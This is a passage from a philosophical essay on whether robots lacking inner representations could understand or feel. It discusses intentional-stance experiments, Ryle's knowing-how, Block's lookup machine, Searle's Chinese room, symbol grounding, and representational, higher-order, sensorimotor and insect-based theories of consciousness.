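The wording of the sentences is also a problem. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated them from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The sentences meant to be mechanistic averaged 4.3, near the middle, and the researchers then revised 15 of the pairs. Some of the final items are still doubtful. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, describe one in which iCub looks at three coins, either because it "thinks it deserves more" or because it "is counting". Counting is the mechanistic option, although many people would call it a mental activity. Schellen and Wykowska also point out that judging photographs of one robot may differ from dealing with a robot in person.

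Other researchers have used machines much closer to Braitenberg's carts. In a 2007 study, Kazunori Terada and colleagues asked people which of Dennett's stances they took towards a motorised chair. People preferred the intentional stance when the chair reacted to them, but not when it moved in a regular cycle. However, Schellen and Wykowska observe that this method relies on people's insight into their own thinking. In another study, children put litter into mobile bins that approached the litter and then twisted and bowed. The researchers concluded that the children attributed intentions to the bins, but the children may only have worked out what they were supposed to do.

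### Talking as if, and believing

A person can describe a robot as wanting something and then, when asked directly, deny that it has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke think the direct question is ambiguous, because people may think it is about whether the robot's mental states are real. They also note that few studies have measured whether mental descriptions help people predict what robots do.

To measure it, they propose adapting a test from child psychology. Suppose a robot's camera records someone putting a ball in a blue box. While the camera is covered, someone else moves the ball to a green box. A person who credits the robot with a false belief will predict that it will look in the blue box. If the robot stores where the ball was, the prediction will probably be right. A purely reactive robot has no record to act on, so the prediction will be wrong unless something else sends the robot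 to the blue box. Unlike a questionnaire about photographs, this test would show when describing simple robots in mental terms misleads people.

In 2025 Edoardo Datteri, who studies human-robot interaction at the University of Milano-Bicocca, questioned whether someone can attribute a mental state to a robot without believing that the robot has it. In Datteri's example, John attributes to a robot the desire to kill him. John can do this without saying so or running away. But Datteri concluded that John must believe the robot has the desire, which already commits him to the desire being real.

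On this account, Heider and Simmel's viewers either believed that the large triangle was angry or did not attribute anger to it. The second is much more plausible. People can accept something for the sake of a prediction or a story without believing it, as Datteri also allows. The dispute is therefore partly about the word "attribute", but it also affects how to interpret the 2019 questionnaire. A participant who chooses "iCub understood" may be stating a belief, playing along with a story or picking the more convenient description. Only a participant who believes the description thinks that robots have minds, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish that participant from the others.

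### The missing question about rationality

Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that current tests of the intentional stance leave out its assumption that the agent is rational. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is low on power and its dock is in the kitchen. Ada and Ben both think it wants to recharge and believes the dock is there. Ada expects it to do whatever makes sense, while Ben thinks it follows a fixed rule that turns it towards the room containing the dock. Both expect it to head for the kitchen. But if the nearest door is shut and another is open, Ada will expect it to use the open one, while Ben may expect it to keep bumping into the shut one.

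Ben has attributed mental states to the vacuum cleaner without taking the intentional stance, and the 2019 questionnaire would not reveal the difference. The difference would be important to Bennett, whose unity condition requires a creature to have various ways of reaching its goal.

Datteri suggests adapting a 1995 experiment with one-year-olds by György Gergely and colleagues. Some infants repeatedly watched a ball curve round an obstacle to reach a target. Others watched it take the same curved path when nothing was in its way. The researchers then removed the obstacle for everyone. Infants who had seen the ball avoid the obstacle were more surprised when it took the familiar curved path than when it went straight. They seemed to expect the ball to take the shortest path available.

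### A robot that describes its own beliefs

A robot's own words might also affect what people attribute to it. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test this with a simulated wheeled robot that looks nothing like a person. The robot drives around a bookshop or a flat while a language model reports what it is doing in one of three styles. The first uses mental terms, such as "I believe I know where I'm going", the second describes the purpose of the robot's movement, and the third gives coordinates and motor commands. Participants would watch a recording of the robot with one of these reports or with none. The proposal includes sample conversations but no results from participants.

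The styles differ in the information they give as well as in their mental vocabulary. A viewer can learn where the robot is going from "I'm heading to the cash location", but not from a list of wheel commands. If viewers predicted better after the first report, the extra information might be the reason. A fairer comparison would name the destination in every style.

This robot does have inner representations. Its program keeps a list of "beliefs", each with a content, a source and a level of confidence, so when it reports being 95 per cent confident of its position, the number can come from a stored value. Other remarks go beyond anything its builders describe. On its way to a bed, it called the bed "the cozy spot where I can rest and recharge", although it had only been sent to a location labelled as a bed. Because the robot makes both remarks in the same voice, a viewer cannot tell which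 one reports an inner state.

### What the words mean and whether they are true

Studies like this can help establish what people mean by a mental word. If "sees red" ordinarily means picking out red things by sight, Jimmy sees red, and an engineer can confirm it by testing the camera and the program. If it means having a felt experience of red, neither that test nor majority opinion settles whether Jimmy has one. The philosophers' lower ratings are no better evidence about Jimmy, because the philosophers read the same short story as everyone else.

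That story did not mention whether Jimmy stored any information about the room, so the answers cannot show whether lay people accept premise 3, that understanding and sentience require inner representations. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that Jimmy keeps a map and others that it reacts only to the current camera image, then comparing their answers.

The studies can also show when people are likely to attribute too much. Chasing, hitting and moving together were enough to make cardboard look angry or afraid, so when a robot moves in these ways, the impression that it has feelings is weak evidence that it does. People could also attribute too little. Someone who relies on the saying that robots have no feelings will deny that a robot is in pain whether or not it is, and asking more people who rely on it would not show that they had made a mistake.

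## Whether a robot without inner representations could understand anything

Premise 3 is that understanding requires inner representations. It draws on a natural picture of skill, in which a cook who understands omelettes has the recipe in mind and follows it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against that picture in the 1940s.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Knowing that bishops move diagonally seems different from knowing how to play chess. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that no amount of knowing-that is enough for knowing-how. In his example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly by failing to see which maxim fits the position.

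Ryle also argued that the recipe picture leads to an infinite regress. Suppose a move is intelligent only if the player has first considered a suitable maxim. People can consider maxims well or badly, since most of the maxims they know are irrelevant at any given moment. To pick the right one intelligently, the player would first have to consider how to pick, and before that how to consider picking, and so on without end, so nobody could ever make an intelligent move.

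The regress is a problem for rules that somebody has to consult, but it does not obviously affect every inner representation. A delivery robot's route planner uses its floor plan without consulting a second plan about how to read the first. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney objects that one can always ask whether a system applies its stored content properly, and that calling the process automatic does not explain why it succeeds. That may be a fair complaint about theories of the human mind, but an engineer can explain exactly why the planner applies the floor plan correctly. The regress shows that representations are never enough for understanding, because at some point a system must be able to use them without consulting another, but some kinds of understanding might still need them.

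Ryle (1949) pointed out in *The Concept of Mind* that performing correctly is not enough for intelligence. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but we do not call them intelligent. A skilled performer is ready to correct lapses, improve on successes and learn from other people's examples. Bäckström and Gustafsson stress that, for Ryle, skill and mere habit differ in form, so we should not expect to find skill by looking for an extra part.

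By this standard, the robot cricket resembles the seal. It steers well but doesn't get better at it, and if a faulty wheel keeps it circling, it has no other method to try. A reactive robot whose connections changed whenever it succeeded would come closer to skill, although its learning would be tacit information rather than a stored rule.

### Whether know-how is knowledge of facts

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* summarises their account with the example of Hannah, who knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, "under a practical mode of presentation", that such-and-such is a way for her to ride one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* shows why they need the practical mode of presentation. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truly tells a learner, "That is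 a way in which you could swim too". The learner now knows a fact about how to swim but might still be unable to swim.

They avoid Ryle's regress by denying that people must deliberately consider a fact before using it. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without first deciding to think about it.

The practical mode of presentation is harder to defend, because it may be no different from know-how. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it does not solve the swimming problem. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, sees no reason to take the whole proposal seriously. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest steps a system can carry out. On that version, a robot that stores its route to the kitchen as a series of motor commands might know how to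 get there, but the robot cricket would not know how to find a song, because it has a circuit instead of instructions.

Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, premise 3 does not follow, because their claim is about what know-how is, not how the knower stores it. Dretske's rat had learned that pressing a lever brings food, though no separate state inside it carried that belief. Tanney makes a similar point about her puppy, Rasteau, who has learned to sit on command. She can say that he knows how to sit when told or that he knows that he should, and in this context both mean the same, without anyone supposing that he has grasped a proposition.

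### Competence without comprehension

Dennett called skilled behaviour of this sort "competence without comprehension". A pocket calculator, for example, does sums without any idea of what a number is. But he thought that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of simpler competences, rather than being a separate ingredient.

An ability can fall short of know-how. In an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks her smoking does it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates the way she taps her cigarette pack, which she does without noticing every time she smokes. Susie can annoy Joe reliably, but she doesn't know how to. If she left the pack in her bag one day, smoking wouldn't annoy him and she wouldn't know what to change. The robot Herbert's ability to collect soda cans fell short of know-how in a similar way. Its hand closed on anything that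 broke the beam between its fingers, so it would presumably have carried home a banana if somebody had handed it one.

In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett mocks the search for mental items by imagining someone who asks what containers a bank uses to hold its "anti-cash". A bank balance is real, but it is not a substance in a box, and understanding may not be one either. The comparison helps opponents of premise 3 less than it seems to, because a bank cannot manage anyone's balance without keeping records.

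### Block's lookup machine

If understanding is only a range of abilities, then anything with the right abilities understands, whatever is inside it. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacks the corresponding view of intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. His argument runs as follows:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
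2. A large enough team could in principle list every conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make them convincing, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. If the person answers with C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.
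4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything anyone types.
5. Yet it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is that of its programmers.

Block concludes that the ability to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that it matters how a system produces its replies.

Most of the dispute is about step 5. Block supports it by pointing out that if the machine makes a clever pun, a programmer must have thought of that pun for that very conversation. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance of his play is really theirs. But Block thinks a machine's intelligence would be its own if its designers gave it general methods of learning and solving problems.

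The method could also control a robot. If its camera produced pictures made of black and white dots, there would be only a finite number of picture sequences of any given length, and the programmers could choose a movement for each.

Block discusses the objection that the list would be impossibly long. There are perhaps 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which fails if a counterexample is logically possible. He also suggests ways to shorten the list, such as limiting the vocabulary to 850 words or storing shared openings only once, though it would still grow exponentially as conversations got longer.

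This is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence by behaviour. It is much weaker against someone who treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because there are too many possible conversations for any real machine to hold long, open-ended ones in this way. They might add that an intelligent system must avoid this combinatorial explosion, but Block replies that this is already a condition on the system's internal workings.

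The lookup machine has to keep a record of the conversation so far, which guides its next reply after the earlier remarks are over. This record passes the test for a stand-in, so the machine does not fail for lack of inner representations. Block says it lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which he admits he cannot define. He also holds that intelligence does not require one particular kind of mechanism, so Martians who reasoned by quite different inner processes from ours would still be intelligent. His argument therefore gives premise 3 no support.

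It does not directly rule out reactive robots either, because they do not work by looking up stored replies. When the robot cricket turned away from a continuous tone, its own circuit produced the behaviour, not a response that Webb and Harrison had written for that situation. The behaviour took very little intelligence, however.

### The Chinese room and the robot reply

Searle gave a different reason to think that behaviour is not enough. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape. He does not know that the people outside regard one batch as a story and another as questions about it. For example, the story might describe a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, and a question might ask whether he ate it. With good enough rules, Searle's answers are as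 good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand any of the Chinese. A computer following the same rules as a program does nothing more than he does, so he concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

A common reply is that the whole room, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not know that the story was about a hamburger.

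Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to things in the world. Searle says this concedes his main point, because it adds something besides the handling of symbols. He also thinks it fails. He imagines sitting inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He would still just be matching shapes, so he concludes that the robot has no intentional states.

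Searle's failure to understand Chinese does not show that the robot fails to understand it, since no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. He cannot so easily answer this by internalizing the whole system, as he did with the original room, because he would also have to take over the camera and the legs. If he could see what the camera saw, he would notice that a certain symbol arrived whenever a hamburger was in front of him, and he would start to learn Chinese. If the camera turned its pictures into symbols before he received them, part of the robot would still be outside him. This removes Searle's reason for being sure that the robot understands nothing, though it does not prove that the robot understands anything.

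Searle's argument is hard to use in defence of premise 3. The room is full of explicit symbols, so if he is right about it, a system can have plenty of them and understand nothing. His argument also concerns programs, and Vehicle 2a does not run one. He would still deny that the cart understands anything, but because it lacks the causal powers of a brain, not because it lacks a map. A test of language is also not a fair test of every kind of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions the possibility of a robot with the beliefs and desires of a dog and no grasp of human language.

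### Grounding symbols in the world

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad developed Searle's complaint into the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every definition leads to more symbols they cannot read. Harnad compared this search to a merry-go-round. He concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from their relation to the world, not from other symbols or from the people who interpret them (*Not Cheating on the Turing Test*, 2022).

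Harnad also suggested how this might happen, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) sets out the steps. A system's senses produce an analogue copy of what they receive. The system reduces this copy to the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another, then attaches simple symbols to the resulting categories. It can build all its other symbols by combining these simple ones. For example, a robot that could pick out lamps and red things by sight might understand "red lamp" before it had seen one.

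According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad objected only to purely symbolic AI and thought that adding neural networks could solve the problem, while Searle also aimed his argument at the networks. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad distinguishes a test of conversation alone from a harder test in which a robot must also deal as well as a person can with the things its words are about.

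In a passage that Müller quotes, Brooks first requires an intelligent system to have representations grounded in the physical world, then reports that after this commitment "the need for traditional symbolic representations soon fades entirely". *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls Harnad's symbol grounding problem ill-posed because it presupposes that a mind is a symbol system.

A reactive robot is almost the reverse of the Chinese room. The room has symbols with no connection to the things they stand for, whereas the robot cricket is in constant contact with sounds but has no symbols that this contact could give meaning to. Its circuit sorts sounds, responding to some pitches and rhythms and not to others, but the robot can use the result only to turn. Unlike the kind of system Harnad proposed, it can't combine "cricket song" with "yesterday" or "behind the wall".

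Contact with the world may not be enough for aboutness either. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) points out that Harnad was concerned with physical reference, which is a narrower problem than aboutness. The vending machine that was moved to Panama was in direct contact with coins, but that contact did not settle whether its state was about quarters or balboas.

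### Original and derived intentionality

Searle thinks that all computers, like the vending machine, have only derived intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the idea with an encyclopedia stored in a computer that answers typed questions. The answers are about Napoleon or icebergs only because people made the system for that purpose, though a naive user might think a mind was replying. A chess computer seems more independent because it has the goal of beating its user, but people gave it that goal too. Dennett and Haugeland say this line of thought has convinced many people that no artefact could think as we do, although it "is not really an argument".

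Believers in original intentionality hold that a person's thoughts are about definite things, whether or not anybody could find out what those things are. Dennett tests this with Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Someone then secretly moves Jones to a planet where the animals that look like horses are "schmorses". Fodor and Searle would say there is a fact about whether Jones, on seeing one, wrongly thinks it is a horse or rightly thinks it is a schmorse, however hard that fact is to discover. Dennett sees no need for such a fact. The vending machine's state comes to be about balboas when somebody chooses the machine to detect them, and he applies the same rules to people.

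Dennett compares a written shopping list with a memorised one. The ink has derived intentionality, and he thinks whatever stores the list in the shopper's brain has exactly the same status. The comparison is imperfect, because the ink does nothing until somebody reads it, whereas the memory guides the shopper without a reader. If the memory needed a reader, Ryle's regress would start again. A delivery robot's floor plan is like the memory, since it steers the robot whether or not anyone looks at it. The floor plan therefore supports Dennett's broader view that there is no sharp line between the aboutness of artefacts and that of minds.

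Neither Searle's view nor Dennett's supports premise 3 as it stands. If Searle is right, giving a robot a floor plan does not bring it any closer to understanding a building, so the lack of a plan cannot be what stops other robots from understanding. If Dennett is right, the plan could contribute to real understanding, but so could a rich set of connections that contains no separate plan.

### Understanding what is present and what is absent

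The best support for premise 3 comes from what a system has to do to understand something. Someone who understands what a lamp is can recognise one and handle it properly. Neither ability requires an inner representation of the lamp, because the lamp is there to supply the signals. A robot might learn by trial and error to grip the stand instead of the hot bulb, and to try again if the lamp slipped. It would then be correcting its own lapses, as Ryle required, but what it had learned might consist entirely of changes in the strength of its connections.

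Knowing that unplugging the lamp will darken the room is an intermediate case. A robot could learn this as Dretske's rat learned about the lever, by coming to pull the plug whenever it needed darkness and the plug was in view. If the plug was behind a sofa, the robot could still find it by searching at random. To go straight to the plug without seeing it, the robot would need something else to guide it, such as a record of where the plug was or a note on the wall. To work out, without trying it, that pulling the plug would also switch off the fridge, the robot would need some kind of model of the wiring.

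An example from Ryle shows why a record can be necessary but not enough. Suppose someone has memorised a list of distances that gives 23 miles for Oxford to Henley. A companion mentions that Nettlebed is on the same road, 5 miles before Henley. If the person cannot work out that Nettlebed is 18 miles from Oxford, Ryle would say that they no longer really know the distance they can recite. But someone in London with no map could not do the sum without remembering the 23 miles.

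Representations are hardest to avoid in thinking about absent things, such as explaining what a lamp is for, planning a journey or wondering what would have happened if the lamp had fallen. Premise 3 is plausible for this kind of understanding, provided that "representation" means a stand-in or model rather than an explicit symbol. Nobody has shown that the premise is true for the practical understanding of things within reach. Someone could refuse to call that "understanding", but then the premise would be true only because of how they used the word.

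Vehicle 2a lacks even a practical understanding of lamps. It cannot tell a lamp from a window, correct a mistake or learn from one. A memory of where the lamp was would not give it any of these abilities, and a robot that had all three when the lamp was in front of it might still keep no record of the lamp after it was removed.

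## Whether sentience requires inner representation

The case for premise 3 was strongest for understanding absent things, but that case does not apply to feeling, because a burnt hand is present while it hurts. Anyone who applies premise 3 to sentience therefore needs a theory of what feeling is, and none is generally accepted. Such a theory may also require inner representations without requiring explicit ones, meaning those that other parts of the system can read and use.

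The cross-wired Vehicle 2b and Webb's robot cricket can serve as test cases, but neither has a model of its own body. *No proof for subjective experience in insects* (Cruse and Schilling, 2016) describes reaCog, a network that controls a six-legged walking robot and contains a model of the robot's whole body. The network can plan ahead and invent new solutions by drawing on memories from outside the current situation. It plans a step by using the model before the legs move, so the model is a stand-in by the tests used earlier.

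### Feeling as what an experience represents

In the 1990s the philosophers Michael Tye and Fred Dretske each argued that how an experience feels depends entirely on what it represents. Their main argument starts from what people notice when they examine their experience. Someone who tries to attend to their experience of a tomato finds only the tomato's redness and roundness, and someone who attends to a pain in the foot finds something wrong with the foot. If there is nothing else to notice, then perhaps how an experience feels is just the set of features it represents things as having.

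Neither Tye nor Dretske thought that this requires concepts or explicit symbols. People can see far more shades of red than they can name or recognise the next day. For Tye, a state represents red if, in normal conditions, it occurs when, and because, something red is present. For Dretske, the state must also have the function of indicating red. These accounts are close to the covariation and indicator senses of "representation", which the current in Vehicle 2b's wires satisfies or nearly satisfies.

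Both therefore add a condition that excludes simple devices. Tye requires the content to be ready to affect what the creature believes and wants, and Vehicle 2b believes and wants nothing. Dretske requires the function to come from nature instead of a builder, so a speedometer does not experience speed. On these theories, premise 3 is true only in a sense of "representation" that makes premise 1 doubtful or false for most robots with working sensors. The argument against robot minds therefore fails, even though the robots lack feeling for other reasons.

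Cruse and Schilling describe an experiment, first performed in 1962, which suggests that a person can represent something without experiencing it. People learned to press a button when a single square appeared on a screen, but not when two squares appeared on either side of that position. The experimenters then showed the single square for about 30 milliseconds, followed by the pair for longer. Participants pressed the button, so something in them had registered the single square, yet they reported seeing only the pair.

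Tye can reply that this content guided the hand without becoming available to belief. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the difference between feeling and not feeling depend on what the rest of the system does with a representation. This doesn't refute Premise 3, which claims only that representation is necessary. Feelings that seem to be about nothing, such as a vague anxiety or the contentless static that Ginsburg and Jablonka imagined, threaten the premise more directly. A representationalist can say that anxiety represents the body as unsettled or the world as threatening. That is often plausible, but if any bodily change can count as the content, it is hard to see what feeling could be evidence against the theory.

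### Thoughts about one's own states

The philosopher David Rosenthal requires much more. On his higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious only if the person has a thought that they are in it. Someone who washes up while absorbed in a conversation may handle a sponge correctly without being conscious of its softness. On Rosenthal's account, they feel the sponge but have no thought that they are feeling it. The thought that makes a state conscious is usually unconscious itself, which prevents an endless series of further thoughts.

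According to higher-order theories, a robot would have to represent its own mental states in thought to be sentient, so a floor plan would not help. The thought need not be a separate record that several processes read, but it does need concepts, however crude. Tye (2016) argues in *Are insects sentient?* that this rules out too much, because a one-year-old can surely feel pain but cannot think of its state as painful. Higher-order theorists reply that a very simple concept would do, perhaps no more than a way of picking out this state from others. It is hard to tell whether a one-year-old has even such a simple concept.

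Critics also ask how one unconscious state could make another conscious. Gennaro, in *In Defense of H.O.T. Theory*, answers that this seems to be a request to solve the "hard problem" of why any physical process comes with feeling at all. The answer is fair, because rival theories have not solved that problem either. Manzotti and Chella (2018), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, make the same complaint about most theories of robot consciousness. They argue that each theory picks out something easier to study, such as shared access to information or skilled interaction with the world, and equates consciousness with it, without explaining why that thing could not happen unconsciously. The complaint applies to theories on both sides of premise 3, so it does not help to choose between them.

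The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert explicitly states that consciousness, at least like a person's, requires symbols. In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, Schubert imagines Bob, who has gone deaf and wears glasses that caption every sound. Bob can chat, remark on a noisy motorbike and name the song on the radio, but he has no sensations of sound. Putting the equipment inside his skull would not change this. Schubert concludes that the symbols must be joined, moment by moment, to the patterns of sound from which the system derived them.

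Bob's case is good evidence that symbols are not enough for sentience, but it does not show that the patterns without the symbols would feel like nothing. Anyone who claims that sentience requires symbols needs to show this. A newborn baby presumably has the patterns and few of the symbols, and most people think newborns feel.

### Models of the self

In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued that people experience themselves as someone because their brains contain a model of the whole organism, set within a model of the world. They cannot recognise this self-model as a model, so they take it for direct contact with themselves. The rubber-hand illusion supports part of this. An experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand in sync, and many people feel the touch on the rubber hand. Where they feel it depends on the brain's model of the body,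 which is wrong in this case.

Some experiences seem to involve no self, which is a difficulty for the view that sentience requires a self-model. Metzinger himself takes these experiences seriously. *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024) draws on hundreds of reports from meditators, some of whom describe awareness without any sense of being someone. One could doubt the reports, since people give them afterwards and have had self-models all their lives. Metzinger responds by tying the self-model to having a first-person point of view and allowing that simpler experience may occur without it. In that case, lacking a self-model does not rule out sentience in the broad sense.

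Having a self-model does not guarantee sentience. Metzinger also requires the self-model to be part of a single model of the present situation, and he thinks animals and machines can have unconscious self-models. The reaCog robot's body model might be one of these.

### The insect argument

Insects are a useful comparison because their brains are small and some of their behaviour resembles that of simple robots. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, argue that they can probably feel. Birch's *The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes this as an argument from analogy, backed by a theory of the human midbrain that the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker proposed. It has three steps:

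1. In people, the capacity for experience depends on structures in and around the midbrain, which combine information from the senses, the body's needs and the body's movements into one model of the moving animal in its surroundings.
2. In insects, a region called the central complex, working with others, does the same job.
3. What is sufficient for experience in people should be sufficient in insects.

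The first step is the most disputed. In *Insect consciousness*, a reply to 19 commentaries, Klein and Barron (2016) point out that damage to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, often removes particular kinds of experience while leaving the person conscious. Damage to deeper structures has far more drastic effects. They also cite a 2012 study of people waking from anaesthesia, in which consciousness returned with very little activity in the cortex.

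The neuroscientist Brian Key disagrees, holding that human experience depends on the cortex. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, Key and colleagues argue that the cortex matters because of the computations it performs, which they describe as a hierarchy of forward models. In an earlier commentary, Key argued that experience requires networks that observe the brain's own sensory processing and represent it again. Klein and Barron replied that if Key means only recurrent networks and neurons that summarise sensory signals, insects have both. Both sides assume that feeling depends on inner models, but they disagree about which ones.

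Cruse and Schilling object to the second and third steps. They argue that separate, fairly simple mechanisms can explain how ants and bees navigate, so there is no evidence that insects have a unified model. The reaCog robot does have the kind of model that Klein and Barron describe, so by their reasoning it should have experiences. Cruse and Schilling see no basis for saying so, because nobody knows which neural activity produces experience. Tye raises a similar doubt about animals, since the same function might come with sentience in creatures like us and without it in creatures whose neurons work differently.

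Klein and Barron replied in 2016 that being able to imagine the function without the feeling proves little, and said they expect science to show where such arguments go wrong. They also rejected the use of Morgan's canon against them, because experience may itself be a "lower" process if it is old and widespread. That is a good reply to anyone who uses premise 2 to deny that insects feel, but it doesn't explain the robot.

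Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, revise the account. They begin with a foraging bee, which has to balance its own hunger, the colony's needs, the cost of flying and the risk of predators. The bee might have to choose between clover, which has plenty of nectar, and poppies, which have only pollen. It should choose the clover if it is running out of energy, and the poppies if it is well fed and its colony is short of pollen. No fixed order of priorities gives both results. Klein and Barron accept that very simple organisms may manage with such an order, citing Brooks's work on robots.

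To choose well, the bee's brain has to correct what it senses for the bee's own movement and combine this with the bee's bodily state and what it has learned about flowers. Klein and Barron use the term "phenomenal interface" for the process that brings all this into a common framework. Its output rates each possible action on several scales at once. They argue that such a system represents the world "from here", with some things attractive and others to be avoided, and that these are the basic features of a subjective point of view.

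The revised theory does not require an insect to have a simple map of itself in its surroundings, which weakens Cruse and Schilling's objection about navigation, or an explicit self. Klein and Barron describe the insect's perspective as "lightweight and tacit", since a creature can represent flowers as near or far without representing itself. The theory does rely on inner stand-ins for the surroundings, though not on explicit symbols, because an insect can hold its heading after losing sight of the landmark it used to set it.

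Klein and Barron think room-cleaning robots are unlikely to have a phenomenal interface, even if someone could describe them as locating themselves and mapping a room. They judge a system by how it solves the problem of choosing actions. The nematode worm *C. elegans* does not qualify, because its drives mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another. They leave open whether other machines could qualify, but they call the crucial transformation "as yet unknown". Nobody can yet check whether reaCog performs this transformation, so the objection about the robot remains unanswered.

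Even if the theory is right, it supports premise 3 only indirectly. Klein and Barron assume that activity in certain brain structures is sufficient for experience and then ask what those structures do. This method can show that a system with a phenomenal interface probably feels, but to conclude that a system without one does not feel, we would also need to know that the interface is necessary for feeling. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on emotion, attention, prediction and sleep and concludes that there is still "no formal certainty" that insects are conscious.

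### Experience as a way of interacting with things

In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed that seeing is a skill. A perceiver has mastered the laws that connect movement with changes in sensation. O'Regan and Noë call these laws sensorimotor contingencies. On their account, the softness of a sponge consists in its giving way when pressed. Seeing and hearing likewise differ in the laws that govern them. Shutting one's eyes stops the sight of a bell but not its sound, and walking towards the bell makes it louder.

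O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, claim that their account has an advantage over theories on which the brain generates sensations. If a neural process produced the feeling of softness, one could always ask why it does not produce a feeling of hardness instead. But it seems impossible to imagine pressing something, finding that it yields just as a sponge does, and feeling hardness.

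They also try to explain why sensations feel like something when thoughts do not. Sensory signals change when the body moves, and sudden changes in them seize attention. Pain holds attention unusually strongly. The sense of balance changes with every movement of the head but does not seize attention in this way, and they think this is why standing upright has no feel comparable to the sound of a bell.

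By these standards, Vehicle 2b meets half the requirements. Its sensor readings change lawfully as it moves, but a sudden flash changes its course without interrupting any thinking, because the vehicle was not thinking. The robot cricket comes slightly closer, since a song can switch off its visual reflex, though this is only one reflex interrupting another.

In *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*, O'Regan argues that sensorimotor laws are not enough for conscious experience. Missile guidance systems and thermostats also engage in sensorimotor interactions, but "surely they do not feel anything". O'Regan therefore adds a form of higher-order access, similar to Rosenthal's, and illustrates it with a dishwashing robot. The robot detects that sponges are soft and plates are hard, so it wipes the plates with the sponge. Nobody would call it conscious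 of the softness for that reason, even if it printed a message that it was checking for softness, because the dishwashing program could generate the message automatically.

To be conscious of the softness, the robot would have to know the wider setting of what it was doing. It would need to be able to turn its attention to the heat of the water, the television in the background or the tiredness in its limbs. It might also consider that there are more dishes than usual, or that reading a book would be more pleasant. O'Regan holds that phenomenal consciousness is just potential access to facts like these and to facts about how touch works and captures attention.

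O'Regan is willing to call this access non-representational. That is believable for the television, which the robot can hear, but much harder to believe for the dishes, because a robot that notices more dishes than usual needs something to stand in for the dishes of other days. So although O'Regan's theory leaves inner representation out of its account of what softness is like, a robot that met all the conditions for feeling softness would almost certainly have some, though it might not be explicit.

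The theory also implies that animals and babies feel pain less than adults do, or perhaps not at all, because they have fewer of the mental abilities that consciousness requires. O'Regan accepts this and concludes that consciousness is a poor guide to animal rights or to whether babies should have anaesthetics. Many readers will take this implication as a reason to reject the theory. In *Heideggerian credentials?*, Paine (2014) makes the related criticism that O'Regan gives emotion no role in what a robot would need in order to feel.

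### Dreams, afterimages and the corner of the eye

A person can dream of a lamp while lying still with their eyes shut. Tye and Dretske can explain this easily, since the dream represents a lamp that is not there, but it is harder to explain if experience consists in interacting with things. In an exchange with O'Regan, Block argues that imagery and dreams can feel very much like seeing even though they follow different laws. If Block turns his head in a dream, he is as likely to find a different object as another side of the same one. Visual imagery can also survive the loss of a person's eyes and motor cortex.

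Afterimages break the usual laws too. Someone who stares at a red rectangle for a minute and then looks at white paper will see a green rectangle, which looks bigger if they move the paper further away. O'Regan replies that the afterimage looks like a surface because much of the activity in the eye is the same as when seeing one, and that it looks odd because it behaves oddly. In a dream, brain activity may resemble the activity of seeing, while the processes that would detect the broken laws are not working normally.

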